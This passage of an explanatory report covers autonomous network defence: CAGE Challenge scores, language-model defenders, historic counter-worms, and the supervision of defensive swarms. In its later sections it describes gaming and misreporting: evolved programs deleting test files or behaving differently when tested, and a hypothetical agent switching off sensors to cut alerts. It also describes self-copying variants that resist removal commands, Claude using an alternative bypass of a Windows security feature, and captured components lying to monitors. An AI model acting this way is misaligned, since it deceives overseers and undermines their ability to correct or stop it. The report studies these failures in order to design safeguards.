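The simulated base has a headquarters network, a contractor's network and two deployed networks. Each deployed network has a restricted zone and an operational zone, with one defending agent per zone. A fifth agent defends all three headquarters zones. The attacker starts in the contractor's network, which has no defender, and always keeps a foothold there. The number of machines in each zone varies between 4 and 16 from one episode to the next, so the agents cannot rely on memorising the layout.

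Simulated users on the machines sometimes open phishing e-mails that let the attacker in, and each user action has a 1% chance of causing a false alert. If users on 70 machines all act at every step, they cause about 350 false alerts in a 500-step episode.

Each agent receives alerts only from the zones it defends. Some agents can also send one another a message of eight bits per step. At each free step, an agent chooses one of these actions:

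| Action | Steps | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 1 | Collects alerts (also runs automatically) |
| Analyse | 2 | Looks for malware on one machine |
| Deploy decoy | 2 | Sets up a false service that raises an alert if the attacker uses it |
| Remove | 3 | Tries to stop the processes already identified as malicious |
| Restore | 5 | Returns a machine to a known good state but interrupts its user's work |
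| Block or allow traffic | 1 | Closes or opens the connection to another zone |

The attacker needs four steps to break into a machine and two more to gain administrator rights on it.

The team loses points when users cannot work, when users connect to a service the attacker controls, and when the attacker disrupts a machine. Priorities change during the episode. The penalty for a failed task in Operational Zone A is normally 1 point, but it rises to 10 while the mission there is under way. The final score is the average over 100 episodes.

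### One alert during a mission

Suppose that during this mission the defender of Operational Zone A receives an alert about one machine. Restoring the machine takes five steps and loses the team 1 point. If the user tries to work twice in that time, the team loses another 20 points. If the alert is genuine and the defender does nothing, assume that the attacker disrupts the machine six times and the team loses 10 points each time.

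The agent can also analyse the machine first and restore it only if it finds malware. Assume that the analysis is always right but gives the attacker time for one disruption. The expected losses are then:

| Chance that the alert is genuine | Do nothing | Restore at once | Analyse first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 21 | 6 |
| 50% | 30 | 21 | 16 |
| 80% | 48 | 21 | 25 |

The agent should analyse first unless the alert is more than about 68% likely to be genuine. It also has to consider the rest of its zone, because a Restore takes five steps, during which the agent can do nothing else and the attacker has time to break into another machine.

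A trained agent uses a policy learned from many similar alerts, without working through this table. The policy favours the actions that led to smaller losses in training. A language-model agent receives the alert as text and might output "analyse" and a sentence of explanation.

### The best scores

Rice and colleagues collected scores that different groups had published for the challenge, and added one for a team that does nothing:

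| Defender | How it chooses actions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Competition winner | Code not released | −114 |
| H-MARL Expert | Expert rules choose between trained policies | −130 |
| ACDZero | Searches ahead through possible actions | −150 |
| H-MARL Meta | A trained policy chooses between other trained policies | −182 |
| KEEP | Trained policy that represents the network as a graph | −194 |
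| No defence | – | −6,593 |

All five defenders avoided at least 97% of the loss that the team suffered without a defence. KEEP came fifth of 14 in the competition. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), by KEEP's designers, describes it as the best entry that did not use heuristics (hand-written rules of thumb). The four entries above it presumably used such rules at least in part, but none of those teams released their code.

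Training had looked stronger in an earlier challenge with a single defender. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) reproduces results in which a trained agent clearly beat a crude rule that could only restore machines. In CAGE Challenge 4, H-MARL Expert, which combines expert rules with trained policies, did better than both fully trained systems in the table, H-MARL Meta and KEEP.

### What the scores leave out

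Rice and colleagues reran KEEP and H-MARL Expert and got scores close to the published ones. They also found that the simulator deducts 1 point for each Restore, a penalty missing from the challenge's penalty tables. In their main comparison, KEEP lost 187 points and H-MARL Expert lost 136. KEEP used about 77 Restores per episode and H-MARL Expert about 37, so this penalty accounts for about 40 of the 51 points between them. An organisation that can restore machines cheaply might therefore see little difference between the two.

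Only 46% of KEEP's Restores were on a machine that the attacker still controlled just before the Restore finished, so KEEP rebuilt about 42 uninfected machines per episode. On a real network, many of these rebuilds would cut off an employee's access to a computer for no reason.

Small differences in score may also be due to chance. KEEP picks its actions partly at random, and two sets of 100 episodes with the same policy and the same starting networks differed by as much as 15 points. The competition's top two entries were less than 5 points apart.

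The simulator can penalise a defender for actions that never happen. If an agent gives an order before its previous action has finished, the simulator discards the order without an error message but still deducts points if the order was a Restore. Both released defenders check whether an agent is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off this check, H-MARL Expert's loss rose from 136 to 282 points, although it carried out exactly the same actions.

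### Unfamiliar attackers

The team that won the first CAGE Challenge trained one policy against each of two attackers and a third policy to choose between them. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that this defender lost an average of about 8 points or fewer in every test. It would have lost 10 points for each step in which an attacker controlled the main server. But the organisers tested it only against the two attackers it had trained on and a third that did nothing.

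In CAGE Challenge 4, Rice and colleagues replaced the standard attacker with one that spent more of its time disrupting machines it already controlled. KEEP's loss rose from 187 to 1,116 points, and H-MARL Expert's from 136 to 843.

This attacker would do more damage against almost any defender, so the sixfold increase doesn't prove that the agents failed to adapt. A better comparison is with a simple rule that reads from the simulator exactly which machines the attacker controls. The figures Rice and colleagues report imply that this rule would lose about 275 points. No real defender knows this much, but the gap between the rule and the agents suggests that better detection could prevent much of the damage.

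Some unfamiliar attackers were easier. Against eight others, KEEP lost between 99 and 206 points. How well it resists one new attacker therefore poorly predicts how well it will resist another.

An organisation that trains KEEP itself may also get a worse defender than the released one. Rice and colleagues repaired faults in the training program and ran it three times with different random starting points. After the same amount of training, the three versions lost 317, 219 and 190 points.

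### A team of language models

Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, compared a team of five language-model agents with five KEEP agents they had retrained. They also enabled both kinds of agent to use the eight-bit messages. Five bits show which defenders' networks an attack seems to come from, two show how badly the agent's own network is affected, and one shows whether the agent is busy. Like the broadcasts in the Purdue design, these messages let an agent act on a threat it has not detected itself.

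| Team | Average score against five attackers | Average running time |
|---|---|---|
| Five KEEP agents | −493 | 45 seconds |
| Five GPT-4o-mini agents | −2,547 | 4,705 seconds |

The language models were about 104 times slower than KEEP, even with GPT-4o-mini, the fastest model tested. At that speed, 100 episodes would take at least 65 hours, while the competition allowed three hours. Castro and colleagues ran only two episodes per experiment. The speed comparison excludes the time needed to train KEEP.

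The language-model team did worse than no defence against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting services. Castro and colleagues thought this was partly a fault of the score, which reflects lost availability better than how much of the network the attacker controls. The defenders may lose very few points when an intruder quietly copies files.

They looked more closely at an agent that used o3-mini, the model that scored best in mixed teams of one language-model agent and four KEEP agents. It deployed many decoys and avoided Restore, perhaps because the prompt stressed that restoring a machine interrupts its user. It also misread messages, for instance by attributing agent 3's message to agent 4. In about 100 of its 499 explanations, the agent ordered an analysis while it was still setting up a decoy. Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator discards such orders. The prompt had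 not given the agent the option to wait.

The comparison favours KEEP in two ways. KEEP had trained on the challenge's reward, while Castro and colleagues deliberately withheld the scoring rules from the language models. The prompt also worked poorly for GPT-4o-mini. In preliminary tests with a single language-model agent, the team using GPT-4o-mini scored −2,888 with plain instructions and −3,810 with a prompt that gave examples and the role of a security expert. Castro and colleagues chose the second style for the main experiment. The same change improved the score with o1-mini from −3,891 to −3,022.

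These models were small even by 2025 standards, so their scores are a poor guide to what the leading models of 2026 could do. Larger models may make fewer mistakes, but they tend to be slower and more expensive.

Another approach uses a language model only during training. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* describes agents that learned faster in CAGE Challenge 2 when a model guided them. The 2025 paper reports that this model took about 3.7 seconds to reply on specialised hardware, whereas the trained agent reacted within milliseconds. For a single alert, 3.7 seconds is fast enough, even against most of the worms described earlier. But if a worm sets off 1,000 alerts and the model handles them one at a time, the last will wait about an hour.

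### From simulation to real machines

The simulator behind the CAGE challenges includes too little of the ordinary user activity found on a real network, and it makes attackers and defenders act in an artificial sequence of steps. It also gives the agents far tidier observations than real logs would.

*Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) discusses transfer between simulators and from simulators to real machines. Rice and colleagues caution that scores from two simulators can be compared only if they mean the same thing in both. KEEP's graph lets it handle networks of different sizes, but every network in the challenge follows the same rules and offers the same few actions, so success there is only a first step towards working on an organisation's own computers.

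Several groups have tested language-model defenders on real or virtual machines instead. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes a defence for test networks that contain both office computers and industrial equipment. Fixed rules respond to obvious signs of attack within a set time, while a language model examines less obvious signs and looks for connections between machines and over time. *BlueSTAR* reports that the model contained attacks that the fixed rules could not, without weakening the defence against other attacks.

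This division of work avoids the queue of 1,000 alerts because most of the urgent and obvious ones never reach the model. BlueSTAR also needs software to extract the important signs from the logs first, because its designers found the raw logs too large and noisy for a language model. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, cites an evaluation in which language models struggled with complex incidents unless they had tools and a structured way of reasoning. IPCopilot, one response to this problem, uses four agents and a tree of subtasks to keep a long investigation in order.

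In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) tested defensive agents on a small network. The agents could request only actions from a fixed list, and the software rejected any report in the wrong format. In 18 trials of an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group, the agents contained the attack 13 times by blocking the attacker's connections. Four reports failed the format check, and in one trial the agent decided to take no action.

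With only eighteen trials, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Every trial included an attack, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agents would block harmless traffic when there is no attack.

Many organisations already use playbooks in their working networks. These are fixed procedures that automatically isolate or rebuild a machine when a known signature appears. A vendor can truthfully describe a product that runs playbooks as autonomous even if it has learned nothing. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production whose responses came from reinforcement learning, and the surveys they cite place this work at the research stage. To show that a product does better than a playbook, a vendor would have to run both on the same incidents and report how many attacks each contained and how many healthy machines each interrupted.

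### Are five agents better than one?

Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, who organised CAGE Challenge 4, chose a team of agents because they expected a single agent to struggle on a large network (*Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*). None of the comparisons above tests whether a team does better than a single agent given the same computing effort. All the CAGE Challenge 4 entries used several agents, and Castro and colleagues changed the kind of agent but always used five.

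A fair test would give the single agent the alerts from every zone and let it give an order in each zone at every step. If five language-model agents each called the model once per step, the single agent would get five calls per step. It could use them to check its decisions, while the team would have to spend some of its effort exchanging messages.

Without such a test, gains from other sources are easily mistaken for gains from teamwork. HC-MARL, a hierarchy of trained agents, scored −146 on a version of the challenge with seven defenders. The agents also had a filter that limited them to actions supported by signs of an intrusion. Without the filter, the same team scored −389.

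Another argument for local agents, apart from efficiency, is that they can keep working when their part of the network is cut off. In CAGE Challenge 4, the operational zone is cut off from all other networks during its mission. A single agent at headquarters could not reach the zone then, which is when mistakes there do the most harm.

### ALOHA

PNNL, where researchers developed the digital ants, has also used a language model to test defences. *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (PNNL, 2026) describes ALOHA (Agentic LLMs for Offensive Heuristic Automation), which recreates known attacks so that people can check whether their defences would stop them.

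When a person gives ALOHA a written description of an attack, it reconstructs the steps using the language model Claude and Caldera, an open-source program for imitating attackers. ALOHA then runs the attack on an isolated copy of the target. If the attack succeeds, people strengthen the defences and ALOHA attacks again. A complex attack may have more than 100 steps, and ALOHA can correct many of its own errors.

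In the summer of 2025, the researchers tried ALOHA on a model of a water treatment plant. PNNL's news release says that defending against an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours, and that reconstructing such an attack would normally take weeks. *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, attributes the time saved to the reconstruction alone and calls the saving PNNL's estimate. Neither account describes human experts rebuilding the same attack for comparison, so the size of the saving is uncertain. Both organisations have an interest in the project's success.

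ALOHA's task is easier to supervise than defending a working network. A mistake may waste some of the researchers' time or leave them with a false picture of their defences, but it does not disconnect anybody's computer. The isolation still matters because in one run, when a tool the researchers had supplied for getting past a Windows security feature failed, Claude found and used a different method.

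## How can defensive software get out of control?

Operators lose control of software when it does something they did not authorise and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. Self-copying programs have overwhelmed real networks, and in laboratories evolved programs have scored well on tests without doing the task the tests were meant to measure. There is no known public report of a defensive swarm doing either. The dangers specific to swarms, such as an intruder taking over part of one, are predictions based on their designs.

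### The Xerox worm

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments with self-copying programs at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The centre had more than 100 Alto computers on its network, and many stood idle at night. The worms used these machines for shared tasks, such as drawing the frames of an animation. They were not defences, although one tested the network's connections.

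Each worm had a target number of machines. The copies on these machines, called segments, regularly sent one another status reports. If a segment stopped reporting, another queried machines one at a time until it found an idle one, then sent it a request to restart and load the worm's program.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and by morning about 100 machines had crashed. If somebody restarted one, the worm soon took it over and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted and failed whenever it started on a new machine.

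If they were right, the worm's size limit could not have contained it. The limit applied only to working segments, and a machine that crashed immediately never became one, so the worm stayed below its target size and tried the next machine.

Some of the machines were in locked rooms, so staff could not switch everything off. Shoch and Hupp had prepared for such an emergency and ended the outbreak by sending a special packet that stopped every segment. But crashed Altos could not restart over the network, so somebody had to go to each one. The worms contained no code for writing to a local disk, which protected the users' files.

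A temporary break in the network could also make a worm grow. Suppose a worm has ten segments and the network splits, leaving five on each side. The segments on each side stop receiving reports from the other five and replace them, so the worm has 20 segments when the connection returns. PNNL's population rules could produce a similar surplus of digital ants, although the same rules should shrink it once the network reconnects.

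Bigger worms put more load on the network because every segment sent its status to every other segment. A worm with n segments needed n × (n − 1) messages for each update, which is 6 messages for 3 segments and 9,900 for 100. Reloading machines after a test also caused trouble, because as many as 120 of them requested their usual program from the same server at once, and it could not serve them all. Shoch and Hupp made each machine wait for a partly random time before sending its request.

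They also made the segments exchange more information and wrote a "worm watcher", a program that could shrink or stop a worm that grew too large. After the initial test period, the worms ran without faults, one for more than a month.

### Welchia and the US Navy

In August 2003 the counter-worm Welchia overloaded networks whose owners had never agreed to run it. It entered Windows computers through a flaw that the Blaster worm also used, deleted Blaster, and downloaded Microsoft's patch for the flaw.

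The Welchia worm produced traffic both when it searched for computers and when it repaired them. UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm* warned of a high volume of ICMP messages, which computers use to test connections. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* reported that networks went down when too many of their PCs downloaded the patch at once. Air Canada was among the companies whose systems slowed severely, according to ITBusiness.ca's *Fear of a white hat*.

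If 50,000 computers download a one-megabyte patch at the same time through a connection that carries 100 megabits a second, they fill it for about 67 minutes. Random delays spread over a whole day would reduce the average load to under 5% of its capacity. But some machines would then wait many hours for the patch, and Blaster could infect them in the meantime.

The Navy Marine Corps Intranet was one of the largest networks that Welchia disrupted. The worm struck at 3:05 p.m. on 18 August and affected only the unclassified part, according to the Navy's statement in Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003). By then, the contractor had moved 96,815 users to the network.

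Accounts of the damage differ:

- Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reported that web services for 50,000 PCs came nearly to a standstill, which is about half of the users.
- *Navy command engages info warfare campaign* put the disruption at about two thirds of roughly 100,000 computers.
- Weaver (2003), in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, repeated a report that three quarters of the network was unusable. He thought the incident should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

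The highest figure is second-hand, and the three figures may measure different things, since a computer without web access can still run its own programs. Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) confirms that users kept their desktop applications and that the network never fully crashed. IT World Canada also reported that the Navy had corrected earlier statements that the network had gone off-line. The contemporary reports are therefore evidence of a severe slowdown, but not of a complete shutdown.

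The Navy announced on Tuesday that it had contained the Welchia worm. The worm was still affecting about 5,000 computers on Thursday, and the network was about 95% operational on Friday. Staff had to visit some small sites because their log-on settings prevented remote repair.

The Navy could have kept Welchia out with a patch that Microsoft had released a month earlier, but it was still testing the patch because previous ones had caused problems. It planned to install the patch that week. Its antivirus software recognised Blaster but not Welchia, and French (2003) reported in *Navy investigates NMCI's Welchia outbreak* that the worm arrived hours before the new signatures. The Navy then used its own distribution system to send the signatures to its workstations. Its experience supports Weaver and Ellis's preference for patch management over counter-worms, but also shows that patch management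 can leave machines unprotected if administrators delay or cannot reach them all.

UC Davis reported that Welchia was programmed to delete itself on 1 January 2004, but the worm had reached the Navy more than four months earlier and did most of its damage there within days.

The Navy's case differs from the one at Xerox because the Navy had not released the program. It shows how much harm a well-meant repair can do, but not how an organisation might lose control of a counter-worm it launched.

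### Programs that exploit their score

Software can also go wrong while staying on one machine and within its computing limits, if it raises its score without doing what its designers wanted.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples from researchers who use evolutionary search. Several involve GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. Its fitness function is usually the number of tests a modified program passes.

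In one experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files, and gave better scores for smaller differences. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still faulty. One program had deleted the text files, so the fitness function had nothing to compare and gave perfect scores to that program and the others in its population.

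The deletion also stopped the selection step from working, because good and useless repairs now had the same score. The researchers found the fault when they looked at the programs themselves.

GenProg exploited other tests in less destructive ways. When the test for a sorting program checked only that the output was in order, an evolved version returned an empty list, which passed because it had no items out of order. When researchers limited processor use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. In each case the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the score or forbidding certain actions.

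These examples cannot show how often such failures occur, because Lehman and colleagues chose the most striking from 90 submissions. None of the examples concerns network defence, but they show that an ordinary search can find a destructive shortcut by chance. The program that deleted the files needed only permission to delete them and a test that rewarded the result.

### A defender that switches off its sensors

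A network defender could find a similar shortcut. Suppose an organisation wants fewer alerts, so it trains a defending agent by reinforcement learning with a penalty of 1 point per alert. The designers expect the agent to remove malware and correct bad settings. They also let it change the sensors' settings, because a badly adjusted sensor produces many false alarms.

Early in training, the agent tries actions partly at random. Removing malware from a machine might prevent three alerts a day, while switching off a sensor prevents all 30 of its daily alerts. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to switch off sensors, and the highest-scoring policy is to switch off every one.

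The designers could add a penalty for missed attacks. Switching off a sensor then pays if

alerts avoided > penalty × missed attacks that somebody discovers

Suppose that switching off any sensor causes the organisation to miss 0.3 attacks a day, or three every ten days. The agent's best choice depends on the penalty and on how noisy the sensor is:

| Penalty for a missed attack | Sensor with 30 alerts a day | Sensor with 120 alerts a day |
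|---|---|---|
| 0 | Switch off | Switch off |
| 200 | Keep on | Switch off |
| 500 | Keep on | Keep on |
| 500, but staff discover only one missed attack in ten | Switch off | Switch off |

The last row describes the main difficulty in moving from a simulator to a working network. A simulator records every attack, so it can apply the penalty each time. On a working network, staff may never discover an attack that the sensors missed. If the agent keeps learning there, it can lower its measured losses by making attacks harder to discover.

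This example is hypothetical, and only an agent that can change the sensors could fail this way. The failure would be hard to notice, because a console with no alerts looks the same whether the network is safe or the sensors are off.

### When could selection favour persistence?

In an ordinary genetic algorithm, candidates survive only if they score well on the fitness function. But if programs copy themselves on working machines, variants that make more copies or are harder for operators to remove could become more common even if they protect nothing.

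Lehman and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three conditions for evolution: replication, variation and differences in fitness. For defensive software to evolve towards persistence:

- the software must produce copies of itself, or other programs must copy it;
- the copies must differ and pass on their differences;
- survival must depend on what happens on the machines where the copies run, and not only on a score that the designers control.

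Suppose that a self-copying defender grows by 10% a day and that operators send daily commands to remove copies they no longer need. The commands remove 10% of the normal copies. A mutant responds to only half of these commands, so they remove 5% of its copies. The daily changes are

normal version: 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99

mutant: 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045

The number of normal copies falls by 1% a day, while the number of mutants grows by 4.5%. If the network starts with 999 normal copies and one mutant, there will be about 280 of each after 128 days, and mutants will outnumber normal copies from then on. The mutant can spread this way without a goal of survival, even if it has lost its ability to detect worms.

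Mutations like this should be rare, because computers normally copy programs exactly and most random changes to a program break it. The suspected corruption at Xerox, for instance, produced a program that crashed. The risk is greater if designers build mutation into the software or let an AI model rewrite it.

One laboratory experiment with self-copying programs shows that selection can defeat a safeguard. Charles Ofria, at Michigan State University, wanted to stop programs in a simulated world from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system paused the world and measured in a separate test how fast the mutant replicated. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

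Replication rates stayed constant at first and then rose. Ofria discovered that the test always used the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and replicated quickly afterwards.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. The programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication. A program that performed them half of the time had a 50% chance of passing. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the normal environment and removing any program that replicated faster than its ancestors.

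This experiment met all three conditions, but the digital ants that PNNL and its partners tested did not:

| System | Copying | Inherited changes | Survival decided where the software runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofria's programs | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from the test |
| Digital ants, 2011 version | Sentinels created more ants of successful types | No | Yes |
| Digital ants, 2012 cluster runs | No, population rules off | No | No |
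| Wake Forest's evolved computer settings | Yes | Yes | No, a remote server scored them |

Even with mutation, an ant in the 2011 version described by Haack and colleagues could have changed only the details in its packet, such as the name of the process it was looking for.

A mutation could make an ant search for "explorer.exe", which runs on practically every Windows desktop, instead of the name of a suspicious program. The ant would then find a match almost everywhere. Such ants would die out if the Sentinels correctly dismissed these matches, but if the Sentinels rewarded them, the ants would multiply and crowd out useful ones.

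### Agents that change themselves

Language-model agents can change without copying themselves or competing to survive, by storing lessons from past tasks, writing new tools or retraining their own model. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such changes made agents less safe.

Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through three rounds of software repairs and store strategies from its earlier attempts. Its underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, did not change. They then asked the agent to write harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% before it had a memory to 54.4% with the stored strategies, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

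In a second experiment, a search optimised an agent system's workflow for coding tasks over 20 rounds. The workflow is the order in which the system calls its model and combines the answers. The winning version made three independent attempts and then selected one. The selection step tended to favour detailed answers, which can do more damage when the request is harmful. In one case, it chose a program that carried out real malicious communication over one that only printed text to simulate it.

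Shao and colleagues also tried simple warnings. They told the first agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, and they told the workflow's selection step to pay attention to safety.

| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The warnings restored about a quarter of the lost refusals in each experiment. In a model that had trained itself on tasks it generated, additional safety training raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below the original level.

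Models that trained themselves became less safe gradually, but memory could cause a sudden drop. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with good ratings. At round 60 its safety score collapsed. Shao and colleagues used only ten test questions at each check, so the size of the collapse is uncertain, but they could identify the event that preceded it from their logs.

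A defensive agent could learn a similar lesson. If analysts rate it highly for closing alerts quickly, its memory may fill with examples of quick closures, and it may also close a genuine alert.

Agents can also acquire weaknesses from outside software. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of the six models refused only 7.28% of the malicious projects. An instruction to check the code for safety raised its refusal rate to 69%. A defensive agent that accepted such a tool could give an intruder access to the machines it was protecting.

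None of these experiments involved network defence, and refusing harmful requests is different from obeying an operator's order to stop. The main memory experiment compared an agent that had stored strategies with one that had none, so it does not show how much of the decline came from the strategies' content and how much any long, unrelated text would have caused. The results are still a reason not to assume that an agent stays as safe as it was when its developers approved it.

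### How an intruder could mislead the ants

A swarm can also fail if an intruder controls part of it. No known report describes this happening to the digital ants, but their design suggests several ways it could happen.

The simplest way is through false pheromone. The 2011 version could not recognise forged ants, so an intruder could send one that was already in the trail-laying state. The Sentinels would pass it from machine to machine and record the trail themselves. If the Sentinels still accepted forged ants, one every five seconds along the same path would keep the trail strong with the 2012 settings.

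Real ants that followed the trail would find a healthy machine and would not renew the trail, so it would soon fade unless the intruder kept renewing it. The deception would mainly waste the ants' time while the intruder worked elsewhere. To trigger a harmful response, such as isolating an important server, the intruder would also have to cause suspicious symptoms on that server, perhaps by overloading it.

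### Captured Sentinels

A captured Sentinel is more dangerous, because it runs the ants' checks and evaluates the results. An intruder with administrator rights on a machine could make its Sentinel report that every check found nothing. Sending more ants or more types of ant would not help, because they all depend on the same Sentinel. Only evidence from elsewhere, such as unusual connections from the captured machine to others, could reveal the intrusion.

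A captured Sentinel could also delete every ant that arrives. In an enclave of 100 machines with ants spread evenly over the grid, it would remove about 1% of the ants at each step. Half would be gone after about 69 steps, or a little over a minute at one step per second. Five captured Sentinels would remove half in about 14 steps. The population rules might replace the lost ants, but only if the Sentinels created new ones at least as fast as the old ones disappeared.

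An intruder might also seal off part of the network. Ants move only up, down, left and right on the grid, so captured Sentinels on all four sides of a block can keep them out. To enclose a square block with k machines on each side, the intruder needs 4k Sentinels:

| Machines inside the block | Sentinels needed to enclose it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 16 | 16 |
| 25 | 20 |
| 36 | 24 |

An intruder can capture the Sentinels inside a block of up to 16 machines with no more effort than it takes to seal off the block. Sealing off a region therefore makes sense only for an intruder who already controls many machines and wants to work freely on even more.

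The population rules could keep the search going inside a sealed region, but the ants' trails could not cross the boundary. The intruder would also need to know the layout of the grid. If the Sergeant occasionally rearranged the grid, the captured machines would no longer surround that region.

The Sergeant creates the map and gives the Sentinels their rules, so an intruder who captured it could direct the ants away from any machine in the enclave without having to capture a boundary.

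### DualTrust

One response to these dangers is to give each part of the system a trust rating based on its behaviour. This method suits ants poorly. *Dualtrust* (2010), a master's thesis from Washington State University, points out that ants are small, live briefly and communicate only indirectly. An ant may disappear before anyone has collected enough evidence to judge it, and an ant that follows a trail has no direct contact with the ant that laid it.

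*DualTrust* (Maiden, Dionysiou and colleagues, 2011) proposed monitoring the managing programs instead. In the digital ants design, these are the Sentinels and the Sergeant, which are far fewer in number than the ants.

DualTrust models trust between managers in both directions. For the digital ants, a Sergeant would need to assess whether a Sentinel's reports were reliable, and a Sentinel would need to assess whether the Sergeant instructing it was reliable. The model also gives the top-level manager an overview of trust across the system. If the overview showed that a Sentinel was unreliable, the manager could instruct the others to stop sending ants to it or accepting ants from it.

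Maiden and colleagues presented DualTrust as a conceptual model. Any such system would have trouble with a Sentinel that behaved well until an intruder captured it. Suppose a trust score is the share of a Sentinel's reports that proved correct, and 990 of its first 1,000 reports were correct. After its capture, the Sentinel could send 100 false reports before its score fell below 90%. Giving recent reports more weight would reveal the change sooner, but a healthy Sentinel would then also lose its good rating after a few honest errors.

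The score can fall only if somebody finds out the reports are false. If a captured Sentinel reports no problems and no other machine has evidence against it, its record looks the same as a healthy Sentinel's.

Edenhofer, Tomforde and colleagues based a trust system on the way real ants recognise members of their own nest. They simulated it for computing grids, in which many machines share work, and not for intrusion detection. Software agents carry "recognition pheromones" that they cannot remove or counterfeit, so other agents can judge them without a central database. A similar mark could help Sentinels reject forged software ants, but it would not show that a captured Sentinel had lied about the result of a genuine ant's check.

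## How can people supervise and limit such software?

Defensive software has little time to ask a person for permission when a worm spreads fast. In simulations by Moore and colleagues, defenders had about two minutes to start filtering a worm that sent 1,000 probes a second. But software that acts without permission can cut off a healthy machine, and in a hospital or factory, people's safety may depend on that machine.

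Jansen and colleagues recognised this problem in 1999. They wanted detectors to respond automatically, because networks changed quickly and few organisations had enough skilled administrators. The ideal response would remove the intruder, undo the damage and close the route the intruder had used, but they wrote that nobody could automate this because people had great difficulty doing it themselves. Their compromise was to let software contain an attack until an administrator could evaluate it.

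### The Supervisor's role in the digital ants design

In the digital ants design, people set policy and software makes most urgent decisions. Haack and colleagues complained that existing defences placed people too low in the control structure, where they had to make too many decisions in too little time. In their design, the human Supervisor sets policy through the Sergeant, and a Sentinel requests human help only when it cannot classify the ants' evidence.

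The Supervisor may inspect and guide any part of the system, but the designers discouraged direct control to avoid disturbing the swarm. They also wanted each Sergeant to have a digital identity separate from its Supervisor's, so that investigators could tell which had ordered an action. The organisation could still be legally liable for what its Sergeant did.

Fink and Oehmen wanted people to keep ultimate authority without becoming a bottleneck. They also described the ants as a "lights-out" system, one that runs without constant monitoring, and argued that it could not serve large organisations otherwise. These aims are compatible only if the system reliably alerts somebody when it needs attention. In 2012 it could not, because it had no dependable way to recognise a swarm.

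Even if Sentinels request help only in unclear cases, they can create a lot of work for supervisors. If each Sentinel sends one question a week, an enclave of 100 machines produces about 14 questions a day, and a network of 10,000 machines produces about one a minute, day and night. Supervisors could receive fewer questions by letting Sentinels decide more cases themselves, but they would then see fewer of the Sentinels' mistakes.

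This arrangement went largely untested because the interface was unfinished. PNNL had built several experimental displays, but the Sergeant had no user interface in the test version. No published trial measured how quickly a Supervisor could notice and correct a harmful policy.

Research on other kinds of automation gives reason for caution. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators also lose practice while the automation does the work, yet they have to take over in the most unusual cases. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked people to monitor an automatic system during a simulated flight while doing other tasks. The participants missed far more failures when the system's reliability was constant than when it varied.

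These experiments did not involve network defence, but a Supervisor of a quiet "lights-out" system would have a similar job. Regular drills with harmless planted faults could show whether the Supervisor still notices problems. The drills would also take up some of the staff time the automation was supposed to save.

### Fixed code, population caps and expiry times

Supervision works better if the software can do only limited harm before somebody notices a mistake. The digital ants design limits harm partly by having the ants carry no code, so a forged ant cannot bring a new program with it. However, staff have to install any new check on every machine before the ants can use it. The 2011 version avoids this delay by letting Sentinels request missing code from the Sergeant, but an intruder who captured the Sergeant could then distribute harmful code to the whole enclave.

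Fixed code also needs protection on the machine itself. Haack and colleagues did not try to protect their prototype's code from malicious users. They planned to move it into the software that runs virtual machines, where an intruder inside one of those machines would find it harder to change.

Population caps stop the defence from overloading the network. The digital ants' population rules only adjust each ant's chance of survival, so they do not guarantee a maximum. A network device could enforce a strict limit, such as five ants per second from each machine. If each ant is a packet of 500 bytes, 10,000 machines could together send at most 200 megabits of ant traffic per second.

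A strict limit on the number of ants still works if the population rules contain an error, but it also restricts how many useful ants the network can add during an attack. An intruder could fill the quota with forged ants, and the network would then discard real ones. To prevent this, the devices would have to check that each ant is genuine before counting it.

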